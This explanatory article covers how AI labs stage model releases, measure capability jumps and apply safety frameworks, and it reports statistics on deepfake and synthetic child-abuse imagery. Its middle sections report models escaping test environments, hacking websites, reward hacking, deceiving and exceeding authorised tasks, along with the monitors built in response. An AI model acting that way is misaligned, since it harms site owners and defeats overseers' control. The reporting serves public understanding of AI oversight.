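# How AI labs decide to release video, multimodal and long-context models, and how regulators respond to sudden advances

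## What is a release, and what is a capability jump?

For each new model, AI companies decide whether to release it, who can use it, and which abilities to enable. On 19 May 2026, Google released Gemini Omni Flash, which generates video and edits existing footage. The model can change what a filmed person says, but Google launched it with that ability switched off. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the model card (a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards), describes the restriction as applying "for now" and gives no date for lifting it. Paying subscribers began getting the model's other features the same day, in the Gemini app and in Google's video tool Flow, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). Developers had to wait before they could build the model into their own products.

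### Video generators, multimodal models and context windows

A video generator turns a written description or a starting photograph into a clip a few seconds long. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of content, such as text, images, sound and video. A context window is the amount of material a model can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are pieces of words, images or sound. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words.

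Video generation, multimodal input and long context used to be separate subjects, but single models now combine them. In May 2025 Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) listed text and images as the inputs of Veo 3, the company's main video generator at the time. Gemini Omni Flash also accepts sound and video, and Google's developer page *Gemini Omni Flash* lists a context window of 1,048,576 tokens for version 1.1. Users reach other limits long before they fill that window. For example, the same page caps footage submitted for editing at 10 seconds. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images and has a context window of a million tokens, but it outputs only text.

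A model that combines several media also combines the abilities that come with them. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* explains that the model processes text, images, audio and video together, and that a user edits a clip by describing the change in ordinary language. Such a general editor may have abilities that nobody planned to sell as features, and the developer has to decide whether to leave each one in.

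### From internal use to open weights

Developers can release a model to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. According to the paper, more closed systems concentrate power with their developers, while more open ones make risks harder to contain. The table uses these levels and adds what the developer can still do after release.

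| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (internal use) | The developer's own staff | Everything |
| Gradual or staged access | A chosen group first, then wider groups | Everything, and the developer can stop before the next group |
| Hosted access | People with an account in the developer's own app | Abilities, filters, accounts and the model itself, but not the clips that users have already saved |
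| Cloud or API access | Other companies, whose software sends requests to the model | The same, though each change also alters the products that customers have built |
| Downloadable access (open weights) | Anyone who downloads the trained parameters | Future versions only; existing copies keep working |
| Fully open | Anyone, with the training data and code as well | Future versions only; others can also retrain the model from its parts |

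Staged access is mainly a way to move a model through the other levels of access. OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A limited set of organisations got the model first, and OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* that all paying ChatGPT users, and developers using the API, would get it "over the coming days". Business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans got it a day later, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI also staged the model's abilities. At launch, Astra refused advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack on a software flaw, and the company planned to relax those refusals for defenders within weeks.

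A developer can also use two levels of release at once. In November 2026, Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans and through its API but reserved Mythos 5.2, a twin without the same guardrails, for vetted groups, according to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026). Whether Anthropic had "released" its strongest model depends on which twin one means.

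Developers can still change or withdraw a model after releasing it as a hosted product or through an API. By August 2026, for example, Google listed the preview version of Gemini Omni Flash as shut down, so any customer whose software still called it had to move to version 1.1. Keeping control of a model is easier than knowing how people use it. OpenAI offers eligible API customers Zero Data Retention, under which it does not store their requests, so it has less to search if it later suspects misuse.

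A developer that releases a model's weights openly loses control over the copies people download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as having unrestricted open weights, and Claude Fable 5 as available by API. Moonshot can publish a better or safer Kimi, but it cannot recall the copies of K2.6 that people already have. This matters most when an ability is discovered after release. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The test ran offline, in a closed environment, and the same approach failed against Chrome. A company hosting such a model could have added a filter that week, but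 no one could have added it to copies on other people's machines.

A developer can therefore open up access to a model at any time, but can restrict it again only if the weights have not left its servers. This is a good reason to start closed when the risks are unclear. It does not settle how long to stay closed, because Solaiman's concern about concentrated power becomes more serious the longer one company alone decides who may use a powerful system.

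### A jump on a general index

A capability jump is an advance between successive models that is larger, or comes earlier, than the previous trend implied. To identify one, an observer needs a scale for measuring capability, the previous trend on that scale, and the dates of both models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index supplies a scale for general ability. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number per model, which allows comparisons across years even after the older tests have become too easy to tell models apart. For each benchmark Epoch fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which in its usual form reads:

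expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(E − d)))

Here E is the model's place on the index, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model whose E equals d should score one half. When a is large, a gain of a few index points can raise a model's score from near zero to nearly perfect. The index's units are arbitrary, and are set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

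Epoch AI estimated the trend by fitting a straight line to 13 models that each set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. All were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models of the earlier period.

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and scored 174, 5 points above the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Scores usually rise 14 points a year, so a 5-point gain equals about 4.3 months of progress.

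Whether those 5 points are a jump depends on how long they took. Astra came out on 3 September 2026, 67 days before Fable 5.2. On trend, the record would have risen about 2.6 points in that time. It rose nearly twice as much, making 4.3 months of expected progress in 2.2 months. If Astra had come out at the start of July, the same gain would have been on trend, and if it had come out in January, the gain would have been a slowdown.

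Fable 5.2's lead is larger when measured from Epoch's trend line, which stood at about 167.9 on the day the model came out. Its score of 174 was 6.1 points above the line, which would not reach that level until about mid-April 2027. But Astra was already 3.7 points above the line on its own release day, so most of Fable 5.2's lead over the line existed before Anthropic released it. That lead shows how far the whole frontier is ahead of its earlier trend, so the comparison with the previous record is the better measure of what one release added.

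A score of 174 is unusual under the old trend but not impossible. Epoch AI computes a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times in ten, and on 9 November the top of that range was about 173.9. Bogaart and colleagues called the score notable and added that it was "just one data point". A model's score can also change without a retest, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. A change of statistical method in autumn 2026 moved the stronger models by about one point on average. Taking a whole point off the gain would still leave a jump of 4 points, or 3.4 months' worth of progress in 2.2 months.

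Different scales can give different results for the same model. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra was more capable than the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. But in the results that OpenAI published at Astra's launch, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many tests. That was barely above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 60.9, and below Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Astra improved much more in one specific ability. It scored 39.0% on a test that OpenAI built from software flaws of the previous three months, compared with 5.5% for Sol.

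Composite scores are a reasonable way to notice that a model's abilities have changed, but they are a poor guide to which ones changed and provide little evidence of whether the model can do a job. Epoch gave the two models at the top of its index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office, and neither met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). A developer deciding what to switch off therefore needs tests of the specific ability involved.

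### A jump in video

Video needs its own measures. Public rankings of video generators mostly rely on viewers choosing between pairs of clips, and Epoch AI excludes such ratings from its index because its method requires scores between 0 and 1. Clip length, sound and editing are cruder measures, but developers publish them and anyone can compare them.

In May 2025, Google's Veo 3 offered 8-second clips with sound (Google, *Break the silence with Veo 3*). It was the company's first video model to generate its own audio (Fortin, Martins and Odoom, 2025, *Build with Veo 3, now available in the Gemini API*). ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, then made longer clips possible with its Seedance models, which also brought it into dispute with copyright owners. Clip length reached 15 seconds with Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch*) and 30 seconds with Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance,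 2026, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*). Most recently, on 5 November 2026, Google announced 15-second generation and editing at a 30% lower price (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

| Model | Longest clip in one pass | Sound | Work on existing footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 (May 2025) | 8 seconds | Generated with the picture | None listed at launch; inputs are text and images |
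| Seedance 2.0 | 15 seconds | Two-channel, generated with the picture | Edits and extends clips |
| Seedance 2.5 (July 2026) | 30 seconds | Generated with the picture | Edits at chosen timestamps; extends clips to several minutes |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (November 2026) | 15 seconds | Listed for the first Omni Flash in May 2026 | Edits clips of up to 15 seconds |

Clip length is the least trustworthy of the three measures, though it seems the natural one to use. It rose from 8 to 30 seconds in fourteen months, but published limits may reflect decisions about cost or caution rather than what a model can do. Google capped clips from the first Gemini Omni Flash at 10 seconds and said that this was not a technical limit of the model, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much of the later rise to 15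 seconds came from a better model. Length is also harder to compare when users can extend clips, as they can in Seedance 2.5 by adding one 30-second clip to another.

The addition of sound was a more obvious jump, because no trend line is needed to see a change from no audio to some. TechRadar's *Google's Veo 3 marks the end of AI video's 'silent era'* reports that no earlier AI video generator could produce any audio with its video. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of "emerging from the silent era of video generation". That jump happened once, and later models have improved on it gradually.

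Editing changed what users can put into the model. Seedance 2.0 lets them alter chosen regions, characters, actions or sounds in an existing video, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They can also supply reference material for the model to imitate, up to 9 images, 3 videos and 3 audio files according to Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0*. ByteDance raised those limits to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips in version 2.5. Veo 3 worked from text and a still picture, so it generated all the movement and speech in a clip. An editor starts from a recording of real people and events, and can change a few seconds while leaving most of it intact.

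## How does a lab decide that a model is ready?

Before releasing a frontier model, a lab tests it for dangerous abilities, compares the results with published limits and decides whether the safeguards are strong enough. Those limits and the duties attached to them make up the lab's safety framework. OpenAI has the *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind the *Frontier Safety Framework*. All three began as voluntary promises. GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on such frameworks.

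The frameworks leave much to judgement. In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved a model shortly before its planned release, and Anthropic put off training its next one. Both companies gave alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend) as a reason, and neither company's framework has a simple pass mark for it.

### What the thresholds cover

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. In each area, a model counts as High if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and as Critical if it could open a new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, because a thief or an insider could do damage with it before release.

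The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It also covers models that might undermine human control over them. Staff run early-warning tests, which are meant to show that a model is approaching a level while there is still time to prepare. Before launching a model that has reached one, Google reviews a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

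Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in version 3.4 since 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as the newest on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- The model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- The model could take the place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design a new weapon of this kind.
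- People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later.
- The model could automate the work of top research teams, or dramatically speed it up. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

A model meets the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. In the policy's example, a lab normally uses 3 times as much computing power each year and its methods become 3 times as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 9 times. Doubling the speed of progress would fit two such years into one, for a scale-up of 81 times (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough in itself,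 because it does not necessarily double the speed of progress.

Anthropic has said that it meets its own threshold, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI itself. Crossing the threshold does not stop development, but Anthropic then plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for problems, fund ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and submit its risk assessment to outside review.

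Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, but its best-known refusal to release a model was over cyber risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the company judged Mythos 5, the version of Claude Fable 5 without safeguards, too great a cyber risk to release to the public. The US government soon restricted Fable as well.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
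|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; loss of human control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research |
| What crossing one triggers | Safeguards before release (High), or during development too (Critical) | A response plan, and a safety case before launch | Stronger safeguards and a published analysis of the risk |
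| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If a rival is less careful | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, and must announce it | Google's own adoption may depend on what others do | Anthropic does not promise to meet its industry-wide standard alone |

### From the training run to the launch

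Developers start testing a model before training ends, using copies saved along the way. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment each time effective computing power had grown fourfold, or after six months of later improvements. The six-month interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic once missed by three days (Anthropic, 2026). Under its present policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed.

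A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model that fails such a test might succeed for an attacker who uses those techniques. Anthropic also warns in its policy that models may increasingly detect and manipulate tests. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake the real world for a test. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic, it kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after seeing evidence that they were real.

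The lab then has to compare the results with its thresholds, which has become harder as models have improved. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Earlier versions of the company's policy listed specific controls for each level, but it now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. This lets a lab consider evidence that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, but also gives it more room to persuade itself that a model is safe. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

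If a model has crossed a threshold, the lab has to judge whether its safeguards would stop a determined user. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan with four layers. Access controls vary the protections according to the user. Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers, check each exchange as it happens. Afterwards, a model that takes little compute to run scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. Finally, staff look for new ways around the filters and retrain the classifiers against them. Any of these layers can delay a launch, as the classifiers did in 2026.

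Outside testers check some of this work. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic had given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models by November 2026. The policy's requirement for outside review is narrower, applying when a Risk Report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. Anthropic's oversight trust can also request a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their findings.

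Anthropic's outside review is a weaker check because it can end after the company has made its decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report and on any release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. At both companies, the executives responsible for revenue also make the final decision on safety.

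Labs keep monitoring models after launch, and they increasingly monitor models that only their own staff can use. Anthropic's policy requires a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model the company has already analysed. The danger can begin months before customers can use a model, because it may already be able to help build its successor or break out of a test environment.

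### If a rival goes first

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. It dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The company argues that risk depends on what all developers do, so if a careful lab stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful lab loses the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

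Anthropic's new policy goes a little further than The Next Web's description of it as a commitment only to match competitors' safety efforts. If Anthropic has a model past the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with models at that level can already make such an argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

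Anthropic's promise to wait when it is ahead will rarely apply. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the leading American labs as rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lasting lead is hard to find. In a closer race, Anthropic may proceed on the grounds that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If that reasoning plays a major role, both the board and the trust must approve the decision.

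OpenAI has a similar exception that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has written that some protections do society little good unless every major developer adopts them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

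A rival's release can therefore loosen the rules at all three companies, though not automatically. Loosening them makes economic sense for a single lab, but if every lab does it, one careless release can justify the next. OpenAI's duty to announce a change helps because it gives outsiders something to object to. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such written commitments bind labs very much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so the arrangement rests on trust. Anthropic's board must approve changes and the company must publish them, but no outsider can veto them.

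### Deepfakes, persuasion and copyright

These documents offer little help in deciding whether a video generator is safe to release. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An intimate deepfake can ruin one person's life and still fall far below that threshold, as does a copied film character. Anthropic likewise limits its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on social effects.

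The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 and said it would deal with it through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Persuasion fits those criteria badly because its effects are usually gradual and hard to measure. Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, aimed at models that could change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings.

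Product rules have advantages for this kind of harm. A company can ban nude images of real people without first showing that thousands might die, and it can change a filter in a day. Google's decision to launch Gemini Omni Flash without the ability to alter recorded speech looks like such a product decision. But product rules lack the frameworks' formal procedures. Anthropic's policy, for example, does not require the chief executive to sign a published assessment of deepfake risk before a launch.

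### OpenAI's training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks over two incidents of its own, one of them the Mythos 5 test.

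Both companies traced the trouble partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. It may get the reward in ways its trainers never intended, such as cheating on a test or attacking a system in its way. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, described the behaviour as score-seeking and found no sign of a longer-term scheme. That explanation is less alarming, but it means an ordinary training method can produce the problem.

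OpenAI introduced monitoring that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses the model automatically. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Neither company's pause halted releases. On 3 September, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained earlier.

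On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported the decision in the context of a wider industry push to slow the development of increasingly autonomous systems. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) linked it to fierce criticism of OpenAI, whose models had escaped their restraints during training and testing and hacked commercial and government websites.

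Both headlines use the phrase "security concerns", which describes the fault loosely. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The worry was what the model might do during ordinary work for an honest user, whereas a security fault lets an outsider misuse or steal a model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no threshold for deception, so a lab following only its tracked categories could have released such a model.

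OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about two to six weeks after the date it had planned for a new flagship. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

Some of OpenAI's safety staff doubted its priorities. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, had resigned and called its culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 9 October it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information.

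The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

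Without the investigation's findings, an outsider cannot tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. The case is still relevant to how much anyone can rely on outside testing, because an evaluator such as METR gets much of its information from employees. Employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less.

### What Anthropic held back in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published an essay that led to contradictory headlines. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a halt to releases. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and the Associated Press story carried by ABC News described a delay in training. Johnson wrote that the six weeks applied to the model's public release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026)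 reported a release pause in its headline but a training delay in its text.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) covers several separate measures. One is a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay as saying that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The pause on releases is a separate decision made for a different reason, and when it ends depends on the quality of the classifiers.

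| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection of the weights and better alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were below the standard that more capable models require |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While staff continued testing it | Stronger monitoring and controls |
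| Use of each new frontier-advancing model in research on future models | 14 days after training | A trial of a speed limit on AI improving AI |

Training can therefore begin in January at the earliest. Customers would wait longer for the resulting model, since further training and safety tests follow pretraining. Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

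Anthropic's policy did not require it to wait. Since April 2026 the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even when none of its commitments about competitors applies. The delay is therefore evidence of what Anthropic's leaders were willing to do that month, but little evidence of what the policy would make them do under more pressure.

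### Safety reasons and commercial ones

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. On Epoch AI's trend of 14 index points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, a third of the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). His model estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low.

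The 14-day waiting period attracted less attention but may matter more. It applies after every major training run and prevents the newest model from being used to speed up development of the next one. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. His estimates come from one forecasting model with wide uncertainty, so the ranking of the two measures is more reliable than the number of days. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

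Another reason to doubt how much Anthropic gave up is that chips not pretraining one model can do other work. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on their later training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices at the same time. It had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of the people who lead its work on capabilities. These moves are better evidence of sacrifice than the delay, since those people cannot build the next model while they do this work.

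Share offerings make both companies' motives harder to judge. When they paused training in the summer, each was reportedly preparing an offering that would value it at around a trillion dollars. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised a record $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% eleven days later, on the day of Amodei's essay. One day's price cannot show why investors bought, but they plainly did not treat the delay as a disaster. A company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals may gain from a well-publicised pause, and any company about to go public has good reason to avoid releasing a model that hacks its customers.

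On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei responds to such criticism by arguing that a leading company can draw others towards better practice, a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a lab racing to set the standard also encourages its rivals to race on capabilities. Amodei acknowledges that staying ahead speeds up the field and that the strategy works to some extent from second place. He still argues for staying in front because he thinks the leader has more influence, which is plausible but hard to measure.

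Commercial and safety motives thus favoured the same decisions for much of the autumn, so neither hold shows which would take priority if they conflicted. The stated reasons are still credible. OpenAI withheld a finished model while its rivals were selling theirs, and the faults it reported match the behaviour that had forced it to stop training a month earlier. There is less evidence that Anthropic's hold cost it money, but its transfer of staff gives stronger support to its stated reasons. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan after the summer pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and should use the extra time to produce serious preventative controls. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could provide some of that verification in January, if the company lets them report how its chips were used during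 the six weeks and whether its security improved.

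## What harm can video, image and voice models do?

People are already doing harm with video, image and voice models, though it rarely reaches the labs' thresholds. For example, a pensioner loses her savings to a scammer using someone else's face, or a schoolgirl learns that classmates are sharing a fake nude of her. Police, charities and survey researchers have counted some of these harms, but every count misses cases. For elections, researchers can say how much synthetic advertising there is, but not whether it changed anyone's vote.

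### Intimate deepfakes

An intimate deepfake is a nude or sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI without their consent. The maker usually needs only an ordinary photograph and a tool that removes or alters the clothing in it, which is called "nudification". At the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, did this to photographs of women.

The victim of a fake picture suffers whether or not anyone believes it is real. Labelling the picture as AI-made does little to help, because classmates who know it is fake can still share it.

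The best recent evidence on scale comes from a study of children in 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children said their images had been turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, the rate was 1 child in 25. The study used nationally representative household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 and their parents or carers, according to El Ciudadano's *UNICEF Reports 1.2 Million Children Affected by AI-Generated Sexualized Images*. The 1.2 million is therefore an estimate for whole populations. It leaves out children who never found out about an image, and some children may be wrong about how an image was made.

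The evidence on adults is older. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims of such imagery. Image editors have become much better and easier to use since then.

### Sexual images of children

Offenders use image and video models to make new child abuse material, often showing recognisable real children. Some adapt a model to depict a victim whose abuse images are already in circulation, which abuses that child again. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* that investigators find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic images from photographs. They may therefore search for a child who does not exist or overlook a real victim.

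The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to remove it, publishes the most regular counts of such material made with AI. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Videos alone rose from 13 to 3,440 (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 2026). Reports containing AI material rose from 193 to 491 (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026).

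All three growth rates come from the same charity and cover the same year. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, still images fell by about a third in 2025, from roughly 7,000 to under 4,600, while video grew from almost nothing to more than two-fifths of the total. The timing fits the improvement in video generators that year. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*).

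The number of AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse rose again in 2026. The IWF found 6,310 in the first six months, 40% more than the 4,512 it reported for all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. The half-year figure excludes video.

AI material is still a small part of what the charity handles. Its staff confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so the 491 with AI material were about one in 640. The true share would be higher if analysts mistook some synthetic images for photographs. The totals also depend on where analysts look, and one large collection can change a year's figure.

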